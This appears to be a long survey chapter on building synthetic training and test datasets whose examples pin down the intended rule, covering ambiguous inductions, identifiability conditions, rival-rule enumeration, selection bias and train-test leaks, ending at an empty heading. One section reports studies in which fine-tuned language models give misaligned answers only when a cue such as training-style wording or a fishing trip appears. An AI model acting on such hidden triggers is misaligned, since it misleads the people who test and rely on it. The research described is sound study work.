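Alignment researchers have proposed that learners should ask when an instruction could mean two things, as people often do, and they usually introduce the idea with a story about tanks. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) repeats a version in which the US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then found that it had learned to measure brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day.

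The story is poorly documented and may never have happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of it and finds no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the giveaway (brightness, shadows or the way the film was developed), and even whether the system was a neural network. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who suggested at a talk in the early 1960s that a network might have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one appears to have confirmed this. Taylor and colleagues add a similar case that Tom Dietterich described to them from his own laboratory. Staff had prepared microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days, and a classifier told the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

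Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes how a person looking at the tank photographs might see several categories that the labels could mean, such as tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" The person could also make a new picture that separates the possibilities. For the small red circle and the large blue square, the new picture could be a large blue circle. A "yes" would leave only "circle", while a "no" would leave "red" and "small".

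Arbital distinguishes this from asking about borderline cases. A learner that has settled on brightness might generate meaningless pictures of medium brightness and ask for their labels. The user, who sees no tanks in them, answers "not a tank" each time, and the learner concludes that tanks require very bright pictures, which gives it the exact boundary of the wrong rule. Arbital's goal is a learner that notices when two quite different ideas fit the examples. One suggestion is to block the rule already learned, train again and see whether the learner finds another that works.

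*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains a network to produce several different functions that all do well on the labeled data. It then requests labels for the most informative inputs in an unlabeled set and keeps the function that gets the most of them right. Choosing the inputs at random takes substantially more labels, because the functions already agree on many of them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a similar procedure that picks, at each step, the labeled example that eliminates the most surviving shortcuts. This procedure has no worst-case guarantee.

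A stricter version is "Knows What It Knows" learning. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it as a game. For each new input, the learner either gives an answer or declares the input ambiguous and sees a label. It loses if an answer is wrong by more than a set margin, and it should declare ambiguity as rarely as possible. The learner keeps all the models that have done well so far and declares ambiguity only when their predictions differ by more than the margin. With a small finite rule class, it can win with high probability.

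In the eight-object world, such a learner would start with the six single-attribute rules. Three rules still fit after the small red circle and the large blue square, but they disagree on every remaining object, so the learner requests a label for the next one. If that object is a large blue circle and its label is "yes", only "circle" still fits, and the learner requests no more labels.

Suppose the intended rule was instead "circle or red". All three labels would have been the same, but the learner would wrongly label a small red square "no" without asking first, because every surviving rule gives that label. The correct rule has to be in the class from the start, which MIRI names as a main weakness of the method. Taylor and colleagues make the related point that neural networks are often confident in their answers even when the training data gives them no reason to be.

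Widening the class to all 256 rules would protect the learner from this mistake but make the learner useless. The rules that fit the examples would split evenly on every unseen object, so the learner would ask about all six and never predict anything. To ask useful questions, a learner must already treat some rules as plausible and ignore the rest. Asking reduces the number of examples needed, but the designer must still choose a rule class, or a ranking of rules that serves the same purpose.

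In the comments on Arbital, one reader doubted that noticing ambiguity was the hard part. The reader argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two rival ways of classifying a new picture, so the open question was whether it would be motivated to ask. Another replied that this can't be taken for granted if the system is still using induction to learn what a "user" is or what a user wants. The first reader agreed and added that earlier, easier conclusions could guide later ones if someone carefully worked out how much to trust them.

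A small network can't describe the different rules that fit the same examples, as a large language model may be able to, and nobody clarifies which rule is intended while it trains on a fixed dataset. The designer has to think of the other rules beforehand and include examples that exclude them.

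## Choosing examples that determine the rule

Excluding rival rules one at a time is slow, and a designer can easily overlook one. An identifiability condition is a requirement on the training examples that excludes all the rivals in a stated class at once, so that only the intended rule fits. The designer works out the condition once, and the generator then only has to check that each set of examples meets it.

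### A game with hidden rules

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built *Hero's Journey*, a text game, around such conditions. A language model plays a warrior who has to defeat a guardian. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger or merchant, and a role, such as prophet or berserker. A hidden rule links the class and role to the weapon that works. The model reads accounts of earlier fights and then faces a guardian with a combination of class and role that does not appear in those accounts. It must travel to the armory, buy a weapon, travel to the guardian and fight. Four extra accounts that follow no pattern serve as distractions.

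The game has four kinds of weapon rule: additive, compositional, conditional and override. In four parallel tasks, the same kinds of rule determine extra steps, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

### The additive rule worked out

In the additive task, each class and each role contributes a number, and the weapon's size is their sum. The accounts give only this sum. Rangers contribute 2, merchants 1 and captains 0. Prophets contribute 2, berserkers 1 and chirurgeons 0. A ranger who is a prophet therefore needs a weapon of size 4.

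The condition can be drawn as a graph in which each of the six values is a point, and a line joins a class to a role whenever an account shows that pair. Zheng and colleagues require the lines to connect all six points, which takes at least five lines, so five of the nine possible pairs can be enough. The table gives one such choice, with the missing sums in brackets.

| | Prophet | Berserker | Chirurgeon |
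|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 4 | 3 | (2) |
| Merchant | (3) | 2 | 1 |
| Captain | (2) | (1) | 0 |

To find the size for a captain who is a prophet, a learner can follow the lines from "captain" to "prophet", alternately adding and subtracting their sizes: 0 − 1 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 2. The contribution of each class or role in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the contributions of "captain" and "prophet" remain. A connected graph has such a path for every missing pair. The learner can't determine the separate contributions, because raising every class by one and lowering every role by one leaves all nine sums the same, but it doesn't need them, since the weapon depends only on the sum.

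Without the merchant berserker, no line connects ranger, prophet and berserker with merchant, captain and chirurgeon. The four remaining sizes would also fit if rangers contributed 3, prophets 1 and berserkers 0. A ranger chirurgeon would then have size 3 instead of 2, and a merchant prophet size 2 instead of 3. The four remaining lines therefore don't determine any of the five missing sums.

Five pairs are not always enough, since they may leave the graph disconnected. Of the 126 ways to choose five pairs, 81 connect all six values. With six pairs, the number Zheng and colleagues use, 78 of the 84 choices connect them, and the other six omit a class or a role.

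All of this holds only if the learner assumes an additive rule. Five connected pairs cannot test that assumption, because some additive rule fits them whatever their sizes, provided contributions can be negative. A sixth pair gives one check, since under an additive rule its size must match the sum predicted from the other five. If the learner also considers arbitrary tables of sizes, each of the three remaining pairs could have any of the five sizes, so 125 tables fit the six examples.

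### The other three rules

Under the **compositional** rule, the class sets the weapon's size and the role sets its colour. Zheng and colleagues again require a connected graph. Suppose the only accounts describe a ranger prophet, who needed a large red weapon, and a captain berserker, who needed a short grey one. These accounts don't show whether "ranger" sets the size, the colour or neither. Adding another ranger with a different role would help, because the class can't explain a property that differs between the two rangers.

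A learner with stronger assumptions needs fewer examples. If it assumes that each property depends on a single attribute, four pairs are enough: a ranger as prophet and as berserker, and a chirurgeon as merchant and as captain. The first two differ only in colour, the last two differ only in size, and every class and role appears. However, the first two pairs share no class or role with the last two.

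The **conditional** rule has four classes. For rangers and merchants, the role sets the size and the colour is always crimson. For captains and minstrels, the role sets the colour and the size is always long. Each class must appear with at least two roles. If the only ranger is a berserker, nobody can tell whether role affects a ranger's size or colour. Each role must also appear in both groups of classes. If no captain or minstrel is a mender, the examples don't show which colour a mender in that group should have.

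Under the **override** rule, the class sets the weapon size, except that every chirurgeon needs a "great" weapon. Each class must appear with an ordinary role, or its normal size remains unknown. Chirurgeons must appear in at least two classes, mainly to rule out an exception that applies only to, for example, ranger chirurgeons. Zheng and colleagues argue that if the only chirurgeon is a ranger, learners can't distinguish "chirurgeons always need a great weapon" from "rangers always need a great weapon". However, the first requirement already excludes the ranger rule, because it adds a ranger with an ordinary role and a different weapon size.

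It does not exclude every exception of that kind. The test uses a class that never appears as a chirurgeon in the accounts, and a rule that limits the exception to the classes already seen would fit every account. The learner has to assume that the exception covers every class.

### Whether scores follow the condition

If models infer the rule, their scores should improve until the examples determine it and then stop improving. To test this, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B no rule-based accounts, a third of the full set, two thirds, the full set, or twice that many accounts.

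A model can try another weapon after a failure, so the score also rewards succeeding in fewer attempts. If trying every option would take *n* attempts and the model succeeds on attempt *t*, it earns (*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1). This gives 1 for success on the first attempt, 0 for success on the last, and 0.375 for success on the second of five.

On four of the eight tasks, including the compositional and override weapon tasks, scores rose up to the full set of evidence, and doubling it brought no further gain. The earlier gains therefore probably came from information the smaller sets lacked, and not just from more text.

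On the conditional weapon task, scores peaked when the models had only some of the accounts, and then fell. They followed the success rate of a model that copies a random weapon from the accounts, which is more likely to pick the right one when it is among only a few that have appeared. Even with the full set of accounts, the six models in the main comparison scored between 0.23 and 0.38, close to the 0.29 average from trying the rule's six possible weapons in random order. Their accounts met the condition, so missing evidence does not explain the low scores, at least for a learner that considers rules of this form.

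Seven people, two linguists and five paid freelancers, played one version of each task. They averaged 0.64, against 0.51 for the best model. The whole gap came from the tasks with extra steps. On three of the four weapon tasks, at least one model beat the human average, for example 0.93 to 0.75 on the compositional task. People also lost points by mistyping names and walking to the wrong place. Zheng and colleagues call the human results indicative rather than definitive, and seven players are too few to rank people against models. Still, most players could state most of the rules afterwards, so people can find the rules from these accounts.

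### Relying on human reviewers

For richer tasks, designers often can't write down a rule class and derive a condition from it. One example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of such puzzles for 16 concepts, including "inside and outside" and "count".

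The generator builds each task from three parts. A layout determines which objects the grid contains and where they are, a selector picks some of them, and an action changes the selected ones. For instance, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around it. If the selector picks objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the result is an "inside and outside" task. Changing only the selector, so that it picks objects above a reference object, gives an "above and below" task.

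The generator also requires the examples to differ in relevant properties such as shape or number, and for some tasks it allows a configuration in the test grids only if the examples contain it too. Even with these checks, a reviewer of all 1,600 tasks found that 6.2% had either an inconsistent transformation or examples that left the transformation ambiguous. After corrections, all but four tasks passed a second review.

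A reviewer who did not know the intended concepts chose the right one for 96.75% of the tasks. This shows that the concepts are recognisable, but not that the examples in each task determine a unique rule, because many different transformations can involve the same concept, such as the inside of something.

Each task has three examples and ten test grids, because a solver with a nearly correct rule may get a single grid right. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model in the comparison, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%, and no other model solved all ten more often.

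Faulty tasks could explain part of this result. Mondorf and colleagues point out that in 68.88% of the tasks, each test grid could be solved by at least one model, so unsolvable grids do not cause most of the failures. For the other 31%, the evidence that the examples are sufficient comes from the reviewers.

Reviewers check whether the examples fit another rule that seems plausible to them, but a network trained from scratch may learn a rule they would find implausible. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on the tasks' own examples. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the tasks. With 24, it did so in 58.3%, a higher rate than any of the large models achieved. The experiment does not show whether the extra examples excluded rules that no reviewer would consider or simply gave the network more practice.

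### Listing every rival

If a formal language can express all the rules under consideration, a program can check for ambiguity in place of a reviewer. It lists every rule in the language that fits the examples, including the unintended rules that the designer still needs to exclude.

An early example is *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020), which uses pictures of several objects. It sampled two million rules from a grammar and kept 14,929, such as "there is a blue object and the rest are squares". Each exercise has five "yes" pictures and 20 "no" pictures. To pick hard "no" pictures, the program finds other rules that fit the five "yes" pictures, then looks for pictures that fit one of those rules but not the intended one. For example, if the intended rule is "all objects are blue" but "all objects have the same colour" also fits, a picture of only red objects separates them.

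Vedantam and colleagues wanted to test learning under uncertainty, so they did not try to remove every rival rule. They used the full list of rules to calculate how well an ideal learner would do if it considered every rule that fit the examples and gave more weight to shorter ones. This score is a fairer standard than 100% accuracy when the examples fit several rules.

A program that counts rival rules also has to count equivalent rules as one, or the dataset will look far more ambiguous than it is. Some rules differ only in wording, such as "A is greater than B" and "B is less than A". Others are equivalent only because of the data. In *CURI*, no position is above 8 and no size is above 0.7, so rules that require either are never true. Vedantam and colleagues compared the rules' answers on 990,000 pictures and found groups of up to about 80 equivalent rules.

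### When a simpler rule also fits

Listing other rules that fit the examples can reveal that a task is easier than its designer intended. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) studies tasks in which a model sees strings before and after a change and has to find the replacements that produce it. One program replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y", turning "dzexa" into "dzazwa" and then "dzazy". Replacing "exa" with "azy" gives the same result in one step.

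| New example | Two intended replacements | "exa" → "azy" alone |
|---|---|---|
| iiiexa | iiiazy | iiiazy |
| wbawex | wbayzw | wbawex (wrong) |

Adding the first example doesn't exclude the shorter rule, but adding the second does. The two examples look equally informative because their inputs are the same length, as are their outputs. In a saved collection of 1,008 tasks, Du found 23 that a single replacement could solve.

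The program can search exhaustively for replacements that turn "dzexa" into "dzazy". With 17 letters and at most three letters on each side, there are about 27 million possible replacements, but any that works must remove a string that occurs in "dzexa" and insert either nothing or a string that occurs in "dzazy". That leaves 144 candidates to run.

To test how much one example matters, Du built 120 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the last example excluded all single replacements. The language model Qwen3-8B solved 67 tasks when a single replacement was enough, but only 12 when it was not. In 60 of the 67 successes, the model's program fitted the examples that a single replacement could explain but failed both examples designed to exclude single replacements. Without the check, a designer might have credited the model with finding two-step rules.

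Ruling out every one-replacement program doesn't guarantee that the examples identify the intended pair, because other two-step programs may also fit them. On new strings where both intended replacements apply, the models' programs gave the intended output in at most 6% of cases, even when the examples had required two steps. Missing programs counted as failures, so wrong rules don't account for all of the failures.

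### How many random examples it takes

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) counted how many rival rules still fit the examples after each new example was added. In the larger of their two settings, each input has eight attributes that can be low, medium or high, and the rule sets conditions on up to four of them. The learner knows how the conditions combine but not how many there are. The program listed every rule of that form and counted rules with identical answers as one.

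| When the rule gives "yes" | Median rivals after 5 examples | After 12 | After 30 | Most examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 2,091 | 88 | 0 | 31 |
| At least three of four hold | 41,537 | 660 | 4 | 56 |
| At least one of four holds | 95 | 3 | 1 | 76 |

The "at least one" rules have the fewest rivals after five examples, yet they can take the most examples to identify. The number needed depends largely on how often a rival differs from the intended rule. If a rival differs on a share δ of the inputs, it fits all *H* independent examples with probability (1 − δ)<sup>*H*</sup>. A rival that differs on 2% of inputs has a 13% chance of fitting 100 examples and a 1.8% chance of fitting 200. Liu and colleagues use this to show that, with *N* rivals, the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most *N*(1 − δ<sub>min</sub>)<sup>*H*</sup>, where δ<sub>min</sub>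 is the share for the rival closest to the intended rule. Their data contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, so δ is the average of the shares within each label.

With 200 examples, all 48 of their sets determined the rule, and with 100 examples, 47 did. The exception was a set for an "at least one" rule with a single rival left, which the table's last column leaves out. A designer who samples at random therefore can't rely on a large number of examples and should run the count on the actual set.

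Choosing examples by hand can greatly reduce the number needed. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes a system that learns logical rules for planning tasks. The system needed 243 demonstrations on average to get all its rules right, but 77 were enough when people selected demonstrations that each ruled out more possibilities.

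### When the list is too long

Sometimes a proof can replace the list. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from formal language theory about rules that rewrite strings. In one class of these rules, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the *k* − 1 letters before it. A *characteristic sample* for such a rule consists of every string of up to *k* letters, together with its output. With the letters *a* and *b* and *k* = 2, there are six such strings, not counting the empty string, namely *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. From this sample, an algorithm can work out the rule's output for strings of any length, because no rule in the class depends on letters further back.

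The sample grows quickly, however. With five letters and *k* = 3, it has 155 strings.

When it isn't practical to prove that the examples determine the rule or to list every rival rule, designers can check the most likely rivals. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, generated ARC-like grid tasks from a rule language in which one family alone contains 88.4 million programs. Each task has five examples and one test pair. The generator compares the intended rule with up to eight rules that behave most like it, and with every rule that differs from it in one part of the program. Each rival must fail on at least two of the six pairs, because a rival that failed only on the test pair would fit all five examples. Twelve simple solvers, such as one that always copies an example's output, must also fail the task.

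About 71% of the rules tried produced a task that passed. Passing proves only that the eight rival rules checked fail. The program uses an approximate search to find the eight nearest rules, so it can miss a closer one. It may also miss a rule that is quite different from the intended one but happens to agree with it on all six pairs.

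## How hidden correlations enter a generated dataset

A generator can make irrelevant properties predict the answer, so that rules its designer never considered also fit the data. Some of these correlations follow from the task itself. The rest come from the way the program picks, filters, splits and draws its examples, and the designer can usually remove them after noticing them.

### Properties that vary together or never vary

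In the flawed eight-object generator, every circle was red, so colour predicted the label as well as shape did. A small dataset can also contain such a correlation by chance. Suppose it has three circles and three squares, and the generator flips a coin to set each of 100 irrelevant properties in each picture, such as whether a corner is light or dark. Any one property has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the circles from the squares perfectly, so there is a 96% chance that at least one does. With ten circles and ten squares, that chance falls to about 0.02%.

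A property that never varies causes a different problem. If every picture has a grey background, the background can't predict the label, but "circle" and "circle on a grey background" both fit the data. A learner that uses the second rule may fail when the background changes, and testing it on more pictures from the same generator won't expose the problem.

The same thing happens with fixed phrases in fine-tuning data, the examples researchers use to train a finished language model further. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) examines inoculation prompting, a method for teaching a model a good habit from data that also contains a bad one. Researchers include an instruction to show the bad habit in every training prompt, then leave it out after training, hoping the model will show the bad habit only when told to.

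Riché and Warncke trained the language model Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 answers. They wanted it to learn to answer in French but not to write in capitals. When they trained it with one fixed instruction, the model almost entirely stopped answering in French when the instruction was absent. The same wording had accompanied every French answer, so "answer in French" and "answer in French after this sentence" fitted the data equally well. They call this dependence on the instruction *conditionalization*. Training with many rephrasings of the instruction restored the French and kept the capitals suppressed.

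Removing any fixed sentence can weaken what the model learned alongside it, which complicates published results on inoculation prompting. In five of the seven setups that Riché and Warncke took from earlier papers, irrelevant sentences, such as one about honey never spoiling, also suppressed some of what the model had learned. In another setup, irrelevant sentences had the opposite effect. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the published benefit this suppression explains, but it probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used placebo prompts as a control and found that instructions asking for the bad trait reduced emergent misalignment more than the placebos did.

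A fixed context can also make a harmful dataset look harmless. The original study of emergent misalignment included a control dataset in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on it seemed to behave normally. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions were worded like the training prompts, however, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

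Correlations also appear when a designer merges datasets that are sound on their own. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model with public training data. In one of its maths collections, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths collections. About 65% of the answers in that collection used sympy, a Python package for algebra. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it can't run the package and sometimes invents the output.

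To prevent hidden correlations, a generator should draw each irrelevant property independently of the label and of the other properties. It should also vary properties that seem neutral, such as backgrounds and the wording of instructions. Some constants are easy to miss. For example, Riché and Warncke note that models trained with varied instructions can still behave differently when there is no instruction, because the special markers around the instruction were the same in every training example.

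### Correlations created by filtering

Independent draws are not enough if the generator then rejects some of the results. Suppose each picture contains two objects, and the generator flips coins to make each one a circle or a square, and red or blue. The question is whether the two objects have the same shape. The designer also plans to ask questions such as "What is to the left of the red circle?", so the generator rejects any picture with two identical objects. Counting left and right separately, there are 16 equally likely pictures:

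| | Same colour | Different colours |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape | 4 drawn, 0 kept | 4 drawn, 4 kept |
| Different shapes | 4 drawn, 4 kept | 4 drawn, 4 kept |

Before the pictures are filtered to keep the questions well-posed, colour gives no information about the answer. Afterwards, two objects of the same colour always have different shapes. Only a third of the remaining pictures have the answer "same", so the designer may decide to balance the labels. A learner that answers "same" only when the colours differ gets every "same" picture and half of the "different" ones right without using shape. Balancing the labels raises its score from 67% to 75%.

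Statisticians call this selection bias. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes all correlations that arise when a dataset is sampled to selection bias. The effect is weaker when objects have more properties. If the objects can also be small or large, the filter removes only 8 of 64 pictures, and a learner that ignores shape can score at most 62.5% on balanced labels.

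The simplest repair is to skip the filter when the question doesn't require it. Two identical red circles are a good example of "same shape". If other questions do require the filter, the designer can keep equal numbers of "same" and "different" pictures for every combination of irrelevant properties, and drop any combination for which one answer never occurs. With only shape and colour, this leaves just the pictures with two colours. Colour then no longer predicts the answer, but because the objects always differ in colour, the examples can't distinguish "same shape" from "same shape and different colours". With size as a third property, the designer only has to drop pictures in which colour and size both match.

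A filter can also give all the examples it keeps a shared feature. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues discarded every training answer that contained a word starting with "a", so that a model trained on its own answers would still have something to learn. The remaining answers therefore never contained "a", "an", "and" or "are".

### Near-duplicates in the test set

If a test set contains close copies of training examples, a learner can score well by remembering them. This can easily happen with addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by 97, because swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change the answer. For example, 50 + 60 and 60 + 50 both give 13. Researchers use this task to study *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The original experiment assigned a random half of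 the 9,409 ordered pairs to training, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same split.

Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a learner that has seen (60, 50) in training can infer the answer to (50, 60) in the test. If the two numbers in a test pair differ, there is a 50% chance that the training set contains the reversed pair, which is the case for about 2,330 of the 4,705 test pairs. A learner that has memorised the training pairs, and knows only that order doesn't matter, would score about 50%, compared with 1% for guessing.

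*Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses a "disjoint-pair split" to prevent memorisation of pairs, but it counts the two orders of a pair as different pairs, so the reverse of a training pair can still appear in the test set. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), one type of network adds the internal codes for the two numbers before processing them, which makes both orders the same input. A fifth of all pairs are in the training set, so about a fifth of this network's test inputs exactly repeat training inputs. The Transformer in the same study receives the numbers as a sequence and still has to learn that order is irrelevant. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) also adds the codes, specifically so that the network doesn't have to learn this.

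*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measured how much the leak contributes. A small Transformer was trained on a fifth of the pairs modulo 113. When it first got every training pair right, it correctly answered 28% of the test pairs whose mirror image (the same two numbers in reverse order) was in the training set, but only 0.06% of the others. Modulo 61, with a third of the pairs in training, most runs reached 90% accuracy on the mirrored pairs within about 500 updates, while the other test pairs took about 5,400. A single test score would combine the two groups and make the network appear to generalise much earlier than it does.

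Other networks may not use the leak so early. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that, under standard training, a network did not treat *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike until it generalised, even for pairs in the training set. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a separate stage, after memorisation, in which networks acquire symmetries such as this one. A network at that stage could use the leak. Since the designer can't know in advance whether or when a network will do so, it is safer to remove the leak or score the mirrored pairs separately.

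Kumar and Sankaranarayanan both report results for test pairs without a mirror image in training and use a split that keeps both orders of a pair on the same side. At a given size, a training set from this split covers fewer unordered pairs than a random one, because it includes both orders of each pair. Modulo 61, they had to train on 55% of the ordered pairs to cover about as many unordered pairs as a random 33% does. When they trained on only 33% under this split, the one network they tried did not generalise within 15,000 updates.

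*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removes the leak by keeping only one order of each pair. With modulus 53, the best test accuracy was 85%. Raising the modulus to 75 restored the original number of examples and increased accuracy substantially, though not to 100%. Removing duplicates can therefore lower accuracy by shrinking the training set, not only by removing a shortcut.

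*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) uses a stricter test that holds out every pair containing a chosen number, in either order. But a designer can't remove every relation between training and test examples. The pairs (3, 10) and (4, 9) also have the same sum, and a learner that exploits this systematically is close to knowing addition.

The same precaution works for pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues placed pairs of objects at random positions and had networks judge whether the objects were the same. They divided the objects among the training, validation and test sets, so the test set could not contain pairs from training in new positions.

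### Clues left by the drawing program

The code that draws a picture can leave clues to its label. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, tested whether a network could distinguish closed outlines from open ones. Each picture contained a main outline of three to nine straight segments and several stray lines as distractors. To keep the two classes statistically similar, they put a main outline in both and left it open in one. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 99.95% of the pictures correctly.

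In Funke and colleagues' dataset, a network could usually tell whether an outline was closed without following the line all the way round. They showed this by training a second network that combines evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, in pictures 256 pixels wide, and can't follow a line across the picture. It still reached almost 90% accuracy. Only the main outline, not the distractors, had segments shorter than 32 pixels, so a short segment with a loose end showed that the outline was open.

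ResNet-50 probably did not depend much on that clue, because it still did well when the distractors had shorter segments, a change that made the patch network fail. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different width or colour, whereas people scored about 90% with both black and white lines. To avoid both problems, a designer could draw the distractors' segment lengths from the same distribution as the outline's, and vary the width and colour of all the lines.

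In same-or-different tasks, the choice of objects can determine whether a network seems to have learned the relation at all. Tartaglini and colleagues used four kinds of object: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs. They fine-tuned a network that had already learned from pictures with captions. The table gives its accuracy on each kind of test object, where 50% is chance:

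| Training objects | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |

Two coloured shapes with the label "different" differed in shape, texture and colour at once. A network could therefore get every answer right by comparing only colours, but this does not work on black squiggles, which differ only in shape. Tartaglini and colleagues found that networks of this type generally compare colour or texture, and learn to compare shapes only when neither cue is available in the training pictures. However, a badly placed boundary between "same" and "different" explains part of the poor transfer, and one of the five training runs on squiggles transferred much less well than the others.

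Training on plain outlines does not always work either. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes an experiment in which Puebla and Bowers trained convolutional networks on closed curves. The networks tended to classify similar outlines correctly but made mistakes on lines and arrows. *Mind the GAP* (2024) tests its network on 13 other kinds of shape and reports consistent accuracy, though slightly lower for straight lines and rectangles. Testing on other shapes can reveal that a network depends on one drawing style, but only if the new shapes don't share the training shapes' artefact.

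Designers can also use objects that they can describe exactly. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) replaced hand-crafted curves with square patterns of random bits. The curves came from an improvised drawing program, so it was impossible to measure how much the pictures varied or how that variation affected difficulty.

### Uneven label frequencies

If 90% of the labels are "no", a learner can score 90% by always answering "no". Designers usually notice this and balance the totals, as Tartaglini and colleagues did with 3,200 "same" and 3,200 "different" pictures in each set. But labels that are balanced overall can still be unbalanced within groups. If 40 of 50 red objects are labelled "yes" and 40 of 50 blue objects are labelled "no", each label appears 50 times, but colour still predicts 80% of the labels.

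Murray and colleagues found an extreme case in Tülu 3's training data. One collection, meant to teach the model to reject false premises, had about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The right response was always that the person had not invented the thing. Every label was correct, but the form of the question perfectly predicted a denial. The trained model then denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

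They then trained models on different numbers of false and true invention questions. Either removing false questions or adding true ones with correct answers made the models less likely to reject true facts. The models always rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so neither change destroyed the intended skill.

Balancing every group separately becomes impractical as properties are added, because ten two-valued properties define 1,024 groups, more than many toy datasets have examples. A generator can instead produce matched pairs, two inputs that differ only in what the intended rule depends on and so have different labels. For each red circle on a grey background, it adds a red square of the same size, in the same place, on the same background. Every property the generator copies is then equally common under both labels, even if the designer never considered it a possible cue. A filter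 must keep or reject the two pictures together, or it can upset the balance.

### Correlations planted on purpose

Some datasets contain a misleading correlation by design. CLEVR-Hans, which uses pictures like those in CLEVR, has a class of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures for that class, the large cube is always grey, but in the test pictures it can be any colour. A network that learned to look for a grey cube will do worse on the test.

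In a well-known coloured version of MNIST, colour predicts the training labels more accurately than the digit itself, which the learner is meant to use. The task is to tell digits below five from the others, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately reversed. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training group and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test pictures. If the training groups are the same size, a learner that uses only colour scores 85% in training and 10% in the test. One that recognises the digits perfectly scores 75% on both.

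Dubiński and colleagues planted a cue in text recipes and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. Fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes and each contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. Afterwards, none of the model's answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the trip was a fishing trip. For a question about making quick money, the figure rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Because they knew the cue, they could write each question both with and without it.

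When a correlation is accidental, the designer doesn't know which property to test. A planted cue shows whether a learner relies on that particular property, at the chosen strength and alongside the chosen alternative. A network that ignores colour in CLEVR-Hans might still rely on line width in another dataset, and a training method that needs someone to specify colour as the property to ignore can't correct for a property nobody has noticed. Some studies therefore also look for shortcuts in ordinary data. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) trains networks to add or multiply handwritten digits, and pairs the digits at random instead of leaving out combinations to induce a shortcut.

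A dataset with a deliberately planted cue can still contain accidental ones. The test pictures break only the planted correlation, so any clue left by the drawing program remains in both the training and test pictures. For example, when Geirhos and colleagues moved their stars and moons to new places, a network could still have told them apart by counting white pixels.

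## Whether every shortcut can be removed

A designer can remove an accidental cue, such as a line width that differs between two classes, by sampling that property independently of the label. Other cues follow from the intended rule. If the rule is "more circles than squares", a picture with many circles is more likely to be a "yes" unless the designer deliberately prevents it. The best-known argument that designers can't remove all such cues comes from a study of logic puzzles.

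### A network that could have learned the rule

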